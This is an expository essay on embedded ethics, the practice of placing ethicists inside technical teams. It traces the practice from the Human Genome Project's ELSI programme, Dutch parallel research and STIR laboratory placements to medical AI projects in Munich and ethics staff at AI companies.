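# Embedded ethics: placing ethicists inside AI development teams

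## What embedded ethics is and where it came from

Embedded ethics is the practice of having ethicists work as regular participants in a technical team from the start of a project. The ethicist may come from philosophy, medical ethics, sociology or anthropology. They attend the team's meetings, learn enough about the technology to follow the choices the engineers face, and raise ethical questions while the team can still act on them. The practice developed in genomics, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and medicine. A group at the Technical University of Munich proposed it for AI in 2020. Several AI companies employ ethicists or philosophers.

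Two years later, the Munich group set out its proposal more fully in *Embedded ethics* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2022). They define an ethical issue as any uncertainty or disagreement about what to do with a technology, or about how to understand an ethical concept in relation to it. The disagreement may be within the team, in the literature or in society at large. By this definition, a development team faces ethical issues constantly, for instance when it decides who will benefit from a device or chooses training data that may be biased. Many of these choices look purely technical to the people who make them, which is much of the reason for adding an ethicist to the team.

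Research organisations already had other ways of dealing with ethics. An ethics review board examines a study before it starts and can refuse permission. In medical AI, however, boards often see a system only when it reaches a clinical trial, after the developers have finished much of the work. Boards also concentrate on risks to study participants, so they often don't review research on de-identified records. Codes of principles reach developers earlier but are very general. One review that the Munich group cites found 84 documents of AI principles or guidelines, and it is not clear how a programmer should turn "beneficence" into a design choice. Such principles can work in medicine because doctors share aims, professional norms and legal accountability. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt has argued that AI development lacks all three. Outside consultants can be more specific because they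 advise on a particular problem, but somebody has to notice the problem before calling them. McLennan and colleagues therefore reject the on-call arrangement and ask for scheduled exchanges, whether or not anyone on the team thinks there is something to discuss.

An embedded ethicist normally lacks a review board's authority to stop a study. In one of the arrangements the Munich group describes, the lead developer makes the final decision. So when someone reports that ethics work "had an impact", it matters whether the ethicist changed how developers think, changed a technical decision, or stopped something the organisation wanted to do.

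### The timing problem

The argument for involving ethicists early in development usually starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they cannot tell how it will affect society. By the time they can see its effects, it is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

Jongsma and Bredenoord (2020), in *Ethics parallel research*, give the example of organoid biobanks, which store miniature organ-like tissues grown from patients' cells. Some of these tissues can multiply without limit, and they have commercial as well as medical value. When a donor consents, nobody can list all the uses that researchers will later find. Jongsma and Bredenoord favour "consent for governance", in which the biobank tells donors at the outset how it will govern itself and takes on continuing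 duties of privacy, oversight and benefit sharing. Because little is known at the start, this approach is meant to keep later correction easy.

Embedding an ethicist addresses the control half of Collingridge's dilemma more convincingly than the prediction half. It brings the ethicist in while the technology is still easy to change, but it is not enough by itself to predict how society will respond ten years later. Still, an ethicist who follows the experiments week by week is at least less likely to worry about effects the technology could never have.

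### ELSI and the charge of smoothing the path

The Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, made the first large attempt to fund science and the study of its ethics from one budget. In autumn 1988, James Watson, the new head of the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told reporters that part of the money would go to studying the project's effects on society. The programme was called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

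Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues (2024), in *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’*, think the announcement was close to inevitable, although many histories treat it as an improvisation. Watson had taken part in the 1970s disputes over recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different species, which left him worried that public fear would bring regulation. In 1988 he also attended a congressional hearing where the bioethicist Tom Murray called for funding to study the ethical and social problems of genome research.

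According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), ELSI grants began at 3% of the budget of the NIH's genome centre and rose to 5% in 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, gave 3% of its own genome budget. The NIH programme grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020, which were large sums for ethics research. The money went mostly to academics who applied for grants. They studied topics such as genetic discrimination by insurers and employers, the privacy of test results, testing for diseases that have no treatment, and the history of eugenics.

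Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, better consent forms for genomic studies, and the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. These achievements concern what society did with genomics, and had little effect on what genome scientists chose to work on. That was in keeping with the programme's brief, which did not include changing the research. Its two goals, according to *We have never been ELSI researchers*, were to understand the implications of the genome project and to develop policy options.

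The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this a criticism. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* summarises his view that ELSI researchers paid too much attention to social consequences and too little to steering the research upstream, and that a programme inside the genome project could not be independent of it. Others suspected that the programme existed to protect the science. *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, a paper on a later ethics programme, quotes Watson as saying of ELSI, "It kept us from being attacked." The lawyer Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, reported a harsher remark, that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had by then fallen out with the NIH, and people who worked with Watson believed that his concern was sincere. His motives matter less, though, than what happened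 when the working group tried to act independently.

That happened in 1996. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and Andrews resigned, complaining of interference with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied having silenced anyone but said that the group's autonomy had to have limits because it was not a free-standing commission. An outside evaluation then recommended restructuring the group, and by 1997 its advisory role was over. The grants continued and researchers could still publish, but the body that had come closest to making policy no longer existed. Its policy work passed to other committees, few of which Dolan and colleagues regard as truly independent of the NIH.

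Karabin and colleagues distinguish three forms of work on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of science: research that runs alongside the science, ethicists whom scientists consult for advice, and ethicists who sit within large research teams. They find that the embedded form has spread over the past two decades. In their account, it grew out of efforts to contain ELSI and left researchers with a narrower choice of topics and methods. Working more closely with scientists can give ethicists more influence over them or make ethicists more dependent on them, and embedding alone doesn't determine which happens.

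### Dutch ethical parallel research

In the Netherlands, the move toward the laboratory came from philosophers of technology. In 2006, Zwart, van de Poel and colleagues asked in *A Network Approach for Distinguishing Ethical Issues in Research and Development* why researchers so often fail to see the ethical issues in their own projects. They gave two reasons. First, the effects of research usually appear only when its results are used, far from the laboratory in time and place, and among other people. Second, networks of firms, universities and public bodies carry out the research, so no single participant sees the whole.

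Their answer was what the Dutch call ethical parallel research, in which ethical inquiry runs alongside a technical project. The ethicist first gathers information about the technology and the parties involved, then identifies the ethical issues the project raises and prepares a discussion of them with the researchers. The results of that discussion feed back into the project while the design can still change.

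The group tried this on Nereda, a new method of treating waste water that the engineering firm DHV was helping to develop. According to 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, the ethicists found that the innovators needed to pay more attention to harmful secondary emissions, which led to proposals for new technical research. They also found that responsibility can become very unclear in an innovation network unless the partners deliberately sort it out. The emissions finding changed the engineers' research agenda. That is a bigger effect than a change of attitude, but much less than a say in whether anyone should build the reactor.

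Emissions are a hard impact because people can measure them and almost everyone agrees that they are bad. Dutch ethicists became more interested in what they call soft impacts, the changes a technology brings to habits, relationships and moral views. The contraceptive pill is the standard example, since it changed what many people thought about sex and marriage as well as how many children they had. Soft impacts are difficult to assess because people disagree about whether they are harms, and the technology may change the moral standards used to judge them.

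One tool for this difficulty is the technomoral scenario, a short story about a future in which a technology has changed both daily life and moral views. According to 4TU's account of one Dutch project, ordinary scenarios were inadequate because they usually rest on technologists' assessments and treat moral and social questions haphazardly. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding published a more systematic method in 2010. The scenario's writer describes current moral views on the matter, introduces the technology, works out the arguments it would provoke, and judges how the controversy would plausibly be settled. The writer can then repeat the process from that settlement. Readers don't have to believe the story, which is meant to get engineers and users talking about consequences that a risk assessment would leave out.

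Simone van der Burg and Swierstra brought much of this work together in *Ethics on the Laboratory Floor* (2013). One of its cases is the lithium chip, a small device that lets patients with bipolar disorder measure the lithium in their own blood. Lotte Krabbenborg ran workshops in which developers and other interested parties used scenarios to explore how the chip might alter the roles and responsibilities of the people involved. She took the idea from the philosopher John Dewey, who described moral deliberation as a "dramatic rehearsal" of possible actions. A workshop only partly matches what Dewey had in mind, because the participants do not have to live with the choice they rehearse. Still, the participants reflected on their assumptions, and the workshops had some effect on the research and development that followed.

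Other contributors had more modest aims or more doubts. Fern Wickson, who joined an ecotoxicology laboratory and took up its methods, thought such engagement was better suited to building mutual understanding than to changing the type of research. Alfred Nordmann worried that ethics work in the laboratory could become an excuse for neglecting the larger politics of research. No contributor to the book proposed giving up ethics work elsewhere, but Nordmann's worry has some force where a funder pays for a person in the laboratory and considers that sufficient.

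Jongsma and Bredenoord adapted parallel research to biomedicine. They ask the ethicist to disentangle the arguments and interests in a controversy, and to work early in development and "from within", alongside the scientists. They also call for empirical research, public participation and the mapping of hard and soft impacts. Empirical research can reveal things that theoretical analysis alone would probably miss. In interviews, for example, donors with cystic fibrosis described the organoids grown from their cells as both close to them and distant from them, which bears on who should control the tissue. Jongsma and Bredenoord call their approach constructive and say that it concentrates on best practices. This constructive stance may well be what gets ethicists into laboratories, but it is in tension with the view of McLennan and colleagues that ethicists should not assume technology to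 be the best answer to a social need. On germline gene editing, at least, Jongsma and Bredenoord leave open whether anyone should proceed.

### Synthetic biology after ELSI

The most ambitious attempt at collaboration ended badly. It took place at SynBERC, a research centre for synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms with new functions) that opened in 2006 under the leadership of the University of California, Berkeley, with money from the National Science Foundation. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow had a leading part in its "human practices" research programme, where he worked with Gaymon Bennett. They wanted biologists and human scientists to define the problems together, including what the new science was supposed to be good for, rather than take the ELSI role of studying consequences after the biologists had set the goals.

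By 2011 Rabinow had lost the leadership of the programme to the bioengineer Drew Endy. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012) Rabinow and Bennett blamed the biologists' indifference and the unequal power of the two sides, saying that the biologists could ignore the collaboration without harming their careers, and did. The centre's leaders had wanted practical work on safety and security and believed they had not received it. These accounts are compatible, because each side expected the other to fill a role it had never accepted, and the side that controlled the budget prevailed. McLennan and colleagues later advised teams to agree at the start who decides what, and to have a procedure for handling disagreements between ethicists and developers. The dispute at SynBERC shows why this advice is needed, though a procedure would not have made the biologists interested in the collaboration.

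British social scientists met a milder form of the same difficulty. In 2015, Andrew Balmer and colleagues described the roles they had found themselves in while working on synthetic biology projects across the UK. Scientists expected them to represent the public or predict how society would react. At other times they were the critic, or what they called the "wife", who supported the scientists' work without much say in it. In 2016 they offered five rules of thumb for "post-ELSI" collaboration, in which social scientists help to shape the research as well as comment on its implications. Under these rules, both sides should experiment together, take risks, reflect jointly on how they work, talk openly about the goals they do not share, and be neighbourly, which does not require agreement. The rules describe good relations between colleagues but give social scientists no way to insist on anything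 when relations are poor.

Policy makers meanwhile tried to build similar aims into the governance of research. Anticipatory governance, which David Guston and others developed in the United States, combines foresight about possible futures, public engagement, and the integration of social with natural science. Erik Fisher's laboratory placements, known as STIR, are an example of that integration. The European Commission had used the label ELSA (with "aspects" in place of "implications") since 1994, and later turned to responsible research and innovation (RRI), a framework that asks innovators to anticipate effects, reflect, include the public and respond. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014), in *Adapt or perish*, argued that what was new in RRI was its stress on economic benefit, and warned that researchers who work so near to industry may absorb its aims. McLennan and colleagues share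 much of RRI's purpose but distinguish embedded ethics from it in two ways. They refuse to combine ethics with efforts to make products acceptable or marketable, and they do not try to govern innovation, because they think developers will speak openly only to someone who is not regulating them. This is plausible, but an ethicist who renounces governance depends on others for enforcement. The Munich group concedes that regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary to stop embedded ethics from becoming ethics washing, the display of ethics work without any change in conduct.

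### The same name in the classroom

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme (the capitals "CS" stand for computer science) has nearly the same name as embedded ethics, but it places philosophers in courses rather than development teams. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded it after teaching staff noticed how quickly students forgot ethics when they had a technical problem to solve. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes how a module works. A doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy works with the professor of an existing course to choose a topic in it that raises an ethical question. The philosopher then teaches one or two class sessions and designs an assignment. In the machine learning course, students compared theories of wrongful discrimination, studied a mathematical result showing that certain measures of fairness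 conflict, and designed a hiring algorithm whose choices they had to defend.

The pilot ran for three semesters in fourteen courses. In every course, more than 80% of survey respondents found the sessions interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted more ethics in later courses. Grosz and colleagues learned that modules work best when the assignment counts toward the grade and the professor attends the session. By October 2020, about 2,750 students had enrolled in participating courses (Harvard Gazette, 2020). Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it’s possible. Ethically, it’s complicated* (2025) reports that the spread of AI has increased demand. But many students told a columnist for The Harvard Crimson (2023) that the programme had limited reach and came second to the technical content. Another Crimson article noted that a single lecture in a semester-long course is typical.

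The University of Toronto has tested its own modules more closely. Its Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three studies by Diane Horton and colleagues. In 2022 they found that two modules in one course significantly raised students' interest in ethics and their confidence in identifying and discussing ethical issues. In 2023 they found that more modules were not necessarily better, and that a modest number over a degree might be enough to sustain the effect. The 2024 study followed students into work placements, and its results suggest that the modules helped some of them deal with ethical situations there. This is the most interesting of the three findings, but it relies on students' own reports. Greater confidence in raising ethical issues is a change in how developers think, and does not show whether they design systems differently.

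McLennan and colleagues welcome this kind of teaching but doubt that it can replace an ethicist. They argue that applying ethical principles well across many real cases takes long training, and that universities would have to transform their curricula to produce experts in both fields. In their earlier courses, Grosz and colleagues observed that even students who were earnestly committed to ethical reasoning lost sight of it once they were absorbed in a design task. They concluded that students need more frequent practice, but the observation is at least as good a reason to have someone on the team who is not absorbed in the design.

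## How an embedded ethicist works in a research team, and what changes

Erik Fisher, a science policy scholar, developed the most detailed method for working inside a research team. He spent 33 months as an "embedded humanist" in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, then moved to Arizona State University and trained others to use the method. His programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), places a social scientist or humanities scholar in a laboratory for about 12 weeks.

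STIR is based on midstream modulation, which means influencing research through the small decisions scientists make after funding arrives and before a product exists. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham compare research and development to a stream in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*. Funders and policy makers upstream decide what research to authorise, scientists and engineers midstream mostly decide how to carry it out, and users and regulators downstream decide what to do with the results. Midstream modulation is a partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because people working on a technology can see it more concretely than its funders could and change it more easily than its regulators can.

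Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose a modest term, "modulation", which they took from Arie Rip, who thought that people trying to govern research can do little more than adjust what is already going on. A method that starts from this view is poorly suited to asking whether the research should go ahead at all.

### One decision, step by step

The embedded scholar meets each participating researcher regularly, often weekly, to discuss decisions in the researcher's work. In *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, the anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis, who took part in STIR, describes the sheet of paper they use, which is divided into four parts. The opportunity is the situation that calls for a decision. The considerations are whatever bears on it, such as cost or conscience. The alternatives are the possible courses of action, and the outcome is the response the researcher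 settles on. The scholar repeats the exercise over the weeks, hoping the researcher will start to notice considerations and alternatives that had not come up before.

Fisher expects this to happen in three stages. In de facto modulation, social and ethical factors already shape research, whether or not anyone notices. In reflexive modulation, the researcher becomes aware of these factors. In deliberate modulation, the researcher uses that awareness when making a decision.

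*Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) follows one decision through all three stages. A geneticist at DSM, a Dutch health, nutrition and materials company, was engineering yeast to make a product that normally comes from petroleum. He had planned to present a poster at a conference, but the company's business department stopped him. The opportunity was the chance to present. The considerations were his own reputation, the benefit to other scientists and the useful comments they might offer, weighed against the risk of letting competitors know that DSM was working with yeast. He could accept the ban, wait until the process was further developed, or lobby for permission to speak the following year.

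The business department's influence on what the geneticist could publish was the de facto modulation. In the reflexive stage, while discussing it with Steven Flipse, the embedded scholar, he began to consider the commercial reasons of the company, DSM, and remarked that the ban seemed inconsistent with its talk of open innovation. He then decided to lobby, and twelve weeks later he had permission to speak at a conference. By then he was arguing instead that DSM needed to convince the market that its process was unique and much greener than a rival one.

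A decision did change, but the change cannot be attributed to the method alone, because Flipse had also raised the matter with the executives and the team leader. Meanwhile, the geneticist had replaced the moral argument that the scientific community ought to hear about the work with a commercial one. That was probably good tactics, but it meant that nobody settled what, if anything, the company owed to other scientists.

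### What changed in the laboratories

Fisher later trained others with an example from his original study. In 2006, after long observation and many interviews, he worked closely with three graduate engineers for 12 weeks. As Stavrianakis heard the story, a doctoral student remarked that an experimental material was "messy". The experimental design, which came from the laboratory's director, specified no other material. After discussing alternatives with Fisher for some weeks, the student switched to a material that was better for the experiment and the environment, and the switch opened a new line of inquiry for the whole laboratory.

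This was a more substantial change to a technical decision than most later placements achieved. But Fisher had invented the method, took part in the conversations and recorded the result. The student might also have replaced an unsatisfactory material anyway. The greener choice also made for a better experiment, so nobody had to give anything up for it.

The National Science Foundation then paid for a larger trial. Ten doctoral students each worked in two laboratories, nearly always in different countries (Fisher and Guston, 2011, *STIR Annual Report*). The pairs allowed comparisons between countries, but both laboratories in each pair had an embedded scholar, so the trial could not show what would have happened without one. STIR later spread to more than 30 university and company laboratories in a dozen countries.

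The most common change the STIR scholars recorded was in how researchers saw their own work. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." Researchers often began with that view and gave it up after going through the protocol for some weeks. Fisher and Guston write that research decisions changed only occasionally. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from studying the wet part of the cycle to the dry part, and found something there. Conley's laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

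After discussions with Bastien Miorin, a master's student in political science, one researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous. The group could not settle the question. Unlike in Fisher's example, considering ethics had a downside for the researcher, who quickly lost patience. He complained that the whole discussion might have been a "waste of time", since it had slowed his research without a clear benefit. He and Miorin later planned an article arguing that such discussions are still worth having because they expose policy gaps that nobody outside a laboratory would notice.

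*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) came closest to a controlled test. Daan Schuurbiers recruited eight doctoral students in molecular biology, half in Delft and half in Arizona. He followed four for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory, and interviewed the other four, who were meant to serve as controls, only at the beginning and end. He did not report how the controls' answers changed compared with those of the students he followed.

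Schuurbiers's clearest effect on behaviour was that more people wore lab coats. He had noticed that students who wore gloves to protect against a harmful chemical opened cupboards with the gloves still on. When he mentioned this at a laboratory meeting, the group began arguing about safety rules, including the rule on lab coats, which hardly anyone followed. A few days later, several members were wearing them. One had already been thinking of doing so, and seeing a colleague in a coat gave them the courage.

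Schuurbiers calls this first-order learning, in which people get better at meeting standards they already accept. He was more interested in second-order learning, in which they examine the standards themselves. One student had to choose whether to put a human gene or a mouse gene into a microorganism. He had discussed only technical matters with his supervisors, but he admitted to Schuurbiers that he had a moral reservation about the human gene, because the DNA "is still from that person". Schuurbiers asked why that should matter if a gene is only a sequence that a machine can copy, and they went on to discuss public unease about genetic modification and different theories of ethics. The student had already chosen the mouse gene, but the conversation showed that a moral reason had helped to settle an apparently technical choice.

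Schuurbiers values such discussions for the reflection they prompt rather than for any visible change in practice. He found that students became willing to discuss the wider questions once he had helped them with narrower ones, for instance by asking whether a bigger batch of solution would save time. A year and a half later, the director of his second laboratory said that only some of the changes in practice had lasted, and thought these were connected to what the student wanted from the research.

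The study at DSM tested whether the method would work in a company. DSM assigned five researchers from one project, and Flipse met each of them ten times between an opening and a closing interview. He added economic considerations to the protocol's social and technical ones because many industrial decisions depend on them. The study had no comparison group, and Flipse both led the conversations and helped analyse them. At the start, the geneticist could not name an ethical issue he had met in the previous year. By the end, he spoke readily about objections to genetic modification. Another researcher organised a symposium for his colleagues on communicating results, including results on sustainability.

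Flipse and colleagues concede that the participants may have learned to give answers that pleased their interviewer, though they think that actions such as the symposium count against this. A more serious limitation is that, for most of the researchers, the subject that came up most was sustainability, which was also the product's selling point and good for the company's reputation. This overlap makes it easier to persuade companies to try the method, but it also means the study provides little evidence about what happens when an ethical concern would cost the company money. Even so, DSM's managers had hoped for a more general benefit to the company than they saw.

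Later placements also changed researchers' thinking more than their behaviour. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* sorts the effects of a STIR study into awareness, attitude and behaviour. Of the six changes it lists under the connection between science and society, one was in behaviour. Timing also matters. A scholar who joined a clinical trial midway achieved relatively little, perhaps because departing from the trial's protocol could have biased its results. Embedded ethicists are likely to face the same problem once a medical AI system reaches a trial.

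Schuurbiers and Stavrianakis both saw limits in the scholar's position. Schuurbiers pointed out that a guest cannot let criticism spoil relations with the hosts, and has no authority if they disagree seriously about values. Stavrianakis accepted that the STIR protocol makes scientists' reasoning visible, but objected that it begins with whatever the scientists consider relevant and leaves no room for the scholar's own questions. In Basel, a scientist brought up an experiment that had produced a glowing pig, and said it had been done because it was fun. Stavrianakis asked whether the scientist's own work needed any further justification. The scientist said he didn't need any and left the table, and Stavrianakis had no way under STIR to press the point.

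In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011), a commentary on Schuurbiers's study, Brian Wynne suggested working higher up in institutions. That would at least bring the embedded scholar closer to the people who choose the projects, who are seldom doctoral students.

### The Munich proposal for medical AI

In their 2020 proposal and its 2022 elaboration for medical AI, McLennan and colleagues say the ethicist should ideally be a dedicated member of the development team who stays with the project, rather than a scholar who visits for 12 weeks. The ethicist and the developers meet regularly, and the ethicist has to state which ethical theories lie behind a recommendation so that the developers can follow the reasoning and dispute it. In STIR as Flipse practised it, the embedded scholar instead asks questions and tries not to pass judgement.

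The group wants rules on decisions and disagreements settled at the start, which spares the ethicist from negotiating a role in the middle of a dispute. The ethicist may still have little power, since the lead developer may keep the final say. Even then, the ethicist can make sure that the developer hears an objection and has to answer it, which is more than most STIR scholars could insist on.

The Munich group began using the approach in 2019 and has worked in seven health AI projects. It uses nine methods: analysis of who has a stake in the technology, literature reviews, ethnographic observation, interviews with colleagues on the project, focus groups, interviews with patients and other outsiders, analysis of bias, workshops, and joint publication of results. Most of these are ordinary methods of social science and bioethics, but it is unusual for the people using them to belong to the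 project and be able to take their findings straight to the developers.

The concrete results vary. In a dermatology project, the team added a model card to a scientific paper. A model card is a short document that explains what an AI model is for, how well it performs and where it may fail. In work on brain implants, the ethicists argued for exit plans, which settle before a trial begins what will happen to participants and their implants when it ends. An analysis of bias in AI for chest X-rays found that the AI served older women worst.

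The model card changed what the developers published and may help others use the model safely, but adding one does not change the model. The argument for exit plans could matter more, because a participant may come to depend on an implant that nobody has agreed to maintain, but its effect depends on whether the people running trials adopt such plans. The X-ray finding gives developers a specific problem to fix, which a general principle of fairness would not. The Munich group reported all these results itself, without comparison projects, and none of them involved stopping a system that its developers wanted to build. The group also applied the approach to robotics in a project called Responsible Robotics, which ran from 2020 to 2024.

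### When the funder requires ethics

In the Munich projects, the people who designed the method also used it. An interview study examined two large research consortia in the United States where embedded ethics was a condition of federal funding. Both consortia combined biomedicine with AI and spread the work over several institutions. The interviewers spoke to 17 people for about an hour each and read the funding documents. Eight of the 17 had expertise in ethics or bioethics, five in informatics or computer science, and one was a programme officer at a funding agency. The computer and data scientists in the sample had worked on ethics, so the study is better evidence of how ethics work felt to those doing it than of how the other engineers viewed it.

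The funders wanted "ethical and trustworthy AI" and "ethically sourced" data, but one ethicist said nobody knew what the second phrase meant. Without a definition, the teams argued over what counted as ethics work. Some data scientists thought they were already doing ethics when they removed bias from an algorithm. A bioethicist wanted to examine how the data had been collected, who had had a say in it and whom the results might harm. Others disagreed about how openly to share data. The ethicists were used to protecting patients' privacy, while one interviewee thought people paid too little attention to the harm done by withholding data.

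Each side had a reasonable concern, and embedding is supposed to help people work through this kind of difference. But the ethicists had little power to keep the argument going. Continued funding depended on meeting targets for data collection, so the lead investigators had a strong reason to put those targets first. In one consortium, the lead investigator had promised the funder completely open data, which ruled out others' proposals for technical controls on its use. When ethicists wanted to join a discussion of privacy tools, the data collection team considered this outside the ethicists' role.

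Funds for ethics teams often came late. One team planned a community advisory council to advise on data collection, but had no budget for it until a year later, when collection had already begun. The funding agency also replaced some ethics teams that had scored badly in review with better-scoring teams from proposals it had rejected. The new teams had to join projects they had not helped to design and work with colleagues who had not chosen them. There was some logic to this as a way to improve the ethics work, but it treated ethicists as interchangeable and lost the early involvement and familiarity with the team that are the main arguments for embedding them.

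Many of the ethicists ended up as consultants who held office hours and ran seminars. One recalled that the people who came to office hours mostly asked technical questions and rarely ethical ones. This is close to the on-call arrangement that McLennan and colleagues reject, and it failed for the reason they give. Even ethicists who were better integrated had trouble finding time for the issues they noticed. One team broke off its planned research to write a statement on the privacy of data that the consortium was about to release. The statement was not one of the team's deliverables, so writing it left less time for them.

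The interviewees also described exceptions. One said that a project leader's commitment to having ethicists heard had kept them engaged, even though colleagues might not understand their work. In another project, a data scientist ran the ethics work through hackathons, and his team developed shared views about justice without an embedded ethicist. Both cases depended on someone with standing in the project who cared about ethics. The requirement to include ethics did not provide such a person, and the requirement itself was not secure. In 2025 the Trump administration terminated federal grants concerned with health equity and workforce diversity, including some AI ethics initiatives.

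## How ethics staff and philosophers influence AI companies' products

Large technology companies began building ethics teams in about 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to discuss responsible practice. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, opened an ethics unit in 2017. Google published a set of AI principles in 2018, and Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) trace the hiring to a series of scandals, including the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election, racial bias in facial recognition, and battlefield software. Nearly all the employees they interviewed named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Companies hired ethics staff under this pressure without giving them a settled role in product development, so the staff have had to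 find their own ways to influence products.

### Persuading the rest of the company

An ethics owner is an employee responsible for ethical questions across a technology company, which usually means getting people in other departments to do the work. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who held this role or had taken it on themselves, all at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and also drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. Most of the 17 had a background in computer science and only one in the humanities, so few resembled the trained ethicists in the Munich projects.

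One interviewee, who worked for a company that sells software to other businesses, gave talks, ran workshops, reviewed products and openly criticised her own industry. She described her role as turning outside demands into something her colleagues could act on, for instance by making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guideline for screening out problematic customers. Most embedded scholars in laboratories did not come close to influencing a decision as big as whom to sell to.

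Metcalf and colleagues think that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley limit what ethics owners can achieve. One is meritocracy, the belief that people in the industry succeeded because they are the most capable, which encourages engineers to trust their own judgement on ethics too. An engineer who knows better than anyone whether a product could technically cause some harm may dismiss the concern without asking the people who would suffer it. Another is technological solutionism, the belief that social problems have technical answers. It creates demand for checklists and software toolkits, and a completed checklist can make the ethical work look finished. Moss and Metcalf (2020) add in *Ethics Owners* that technology companies are good at solutions that work at scale, while harms depend on particular circumstances.

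Market fundamentalism is the view that companies can do only what is profitable. A senior research leader said that colleagues would ignore an ethics procedure that got in the way and added no value, because nobody made them follow it. An executive worried that a company would be at a disadvantage if it followed rules its rivals ignored. That worry is reasonable for a single company, but it is an argument for rules that bind all of them.

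Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so they learn about ethics mostly from each other's public scandals. An ethics owner who stopped a product would therefore probably leave no public evidence of it, and ethics owners may achieve more through persuasion than outsiders can see.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how ethics staff deal with product teams. It calls these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to build support for their work one colleague at a time. The researchers conducted 25 interviews, four of them with machine learning staff who had no ethics role, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements, legal advice or privacy concerns.

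Most product teams were friendly but short of time. Company leaders set launch dates, and product managers decided how teams could spend their time and money. Teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious objection meant either a delay or a rush to fix the problem. Interviewees reported better results when they saw a product while it was still an idea. This supports involving ethics staff early, although most of the interviewees' companies did not require it.

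Ethics staff also had trouble producing the numbers their companies relied on. When they gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing it down. He saw nobody find such proof while he was there, and the company carried on as before without it. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisation does particular damage to staff whose influence depends on personal relationships.

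Some ethics entrepreneurs adapted by changing their language. A doctoral student who had worked at several companies very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Teams listened to her, and this probably improved some products. But several interviewees described a case in which the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all, and it is awkward to argue for dropping a feature after offering to improve it.

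Few of these employees had the authority to insist on changes. A director at one large company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racially biased algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Although small and informal, this check suggests that some ethics teams never reach the people they are supposed to persuade.

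Ethics staff without formal authority take a personal risk when they raise a problem. One man who started his former company's AI ethics work left because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection. Employees who wanted a product delayed were also holding up launches that their colleagues' promotions depended on. Many interviewees thought the risk was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work, and cited Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

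A small minority of interviewees said their companies had a more formal process, which required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee's approval if the assessment identified a sensitive use. Interviewees mostly liked this, and it has the advantage of not depending on whether an ethicist gets on with a product manager. Both studies rely mainly on what ethics staff said about their own difficulties, and product managers might describe some of these events differently. Ali and colleagues also did their observation in 2022, before chatbots became the industry's main product. But newer products are unlikely to have removed the obstacles, which come more from launch dates, targets and reporting lines than from any particular technology.

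### Workshops with a single team

Google's Moral Imagination programme works with one team at a time. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 70 workshops that the programme's facilitators ran for about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025. Each workshop lasts one or two days and is meant to persuade engineers that the ethical side of their work is as much a part of their job as the technical side. Lange and colleagues chose this format partly because placing a researcher with a team for weeks or months, as STIR does, may be impractical in a company.

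Teams volunteer, usually because a manager or team member has asked for a workshop. A facilitator first talks to that person about the project, then draws on the conversation to write a technomoral scenario about the team's own technology. The workshop has three phases. In the reflect phase, participants play users, regulators, affected communities or people trying to misuse the product, and describe the product from that perspective. In the articulate phase, they discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the product affects, what they are responsible for and what they do not know. In the action phase, they write "responsibility objectives", which are specific commitments to investigate something, change a design or add a review. These objectives are meant to go into the documents the team already uses to set goals and product requirements.

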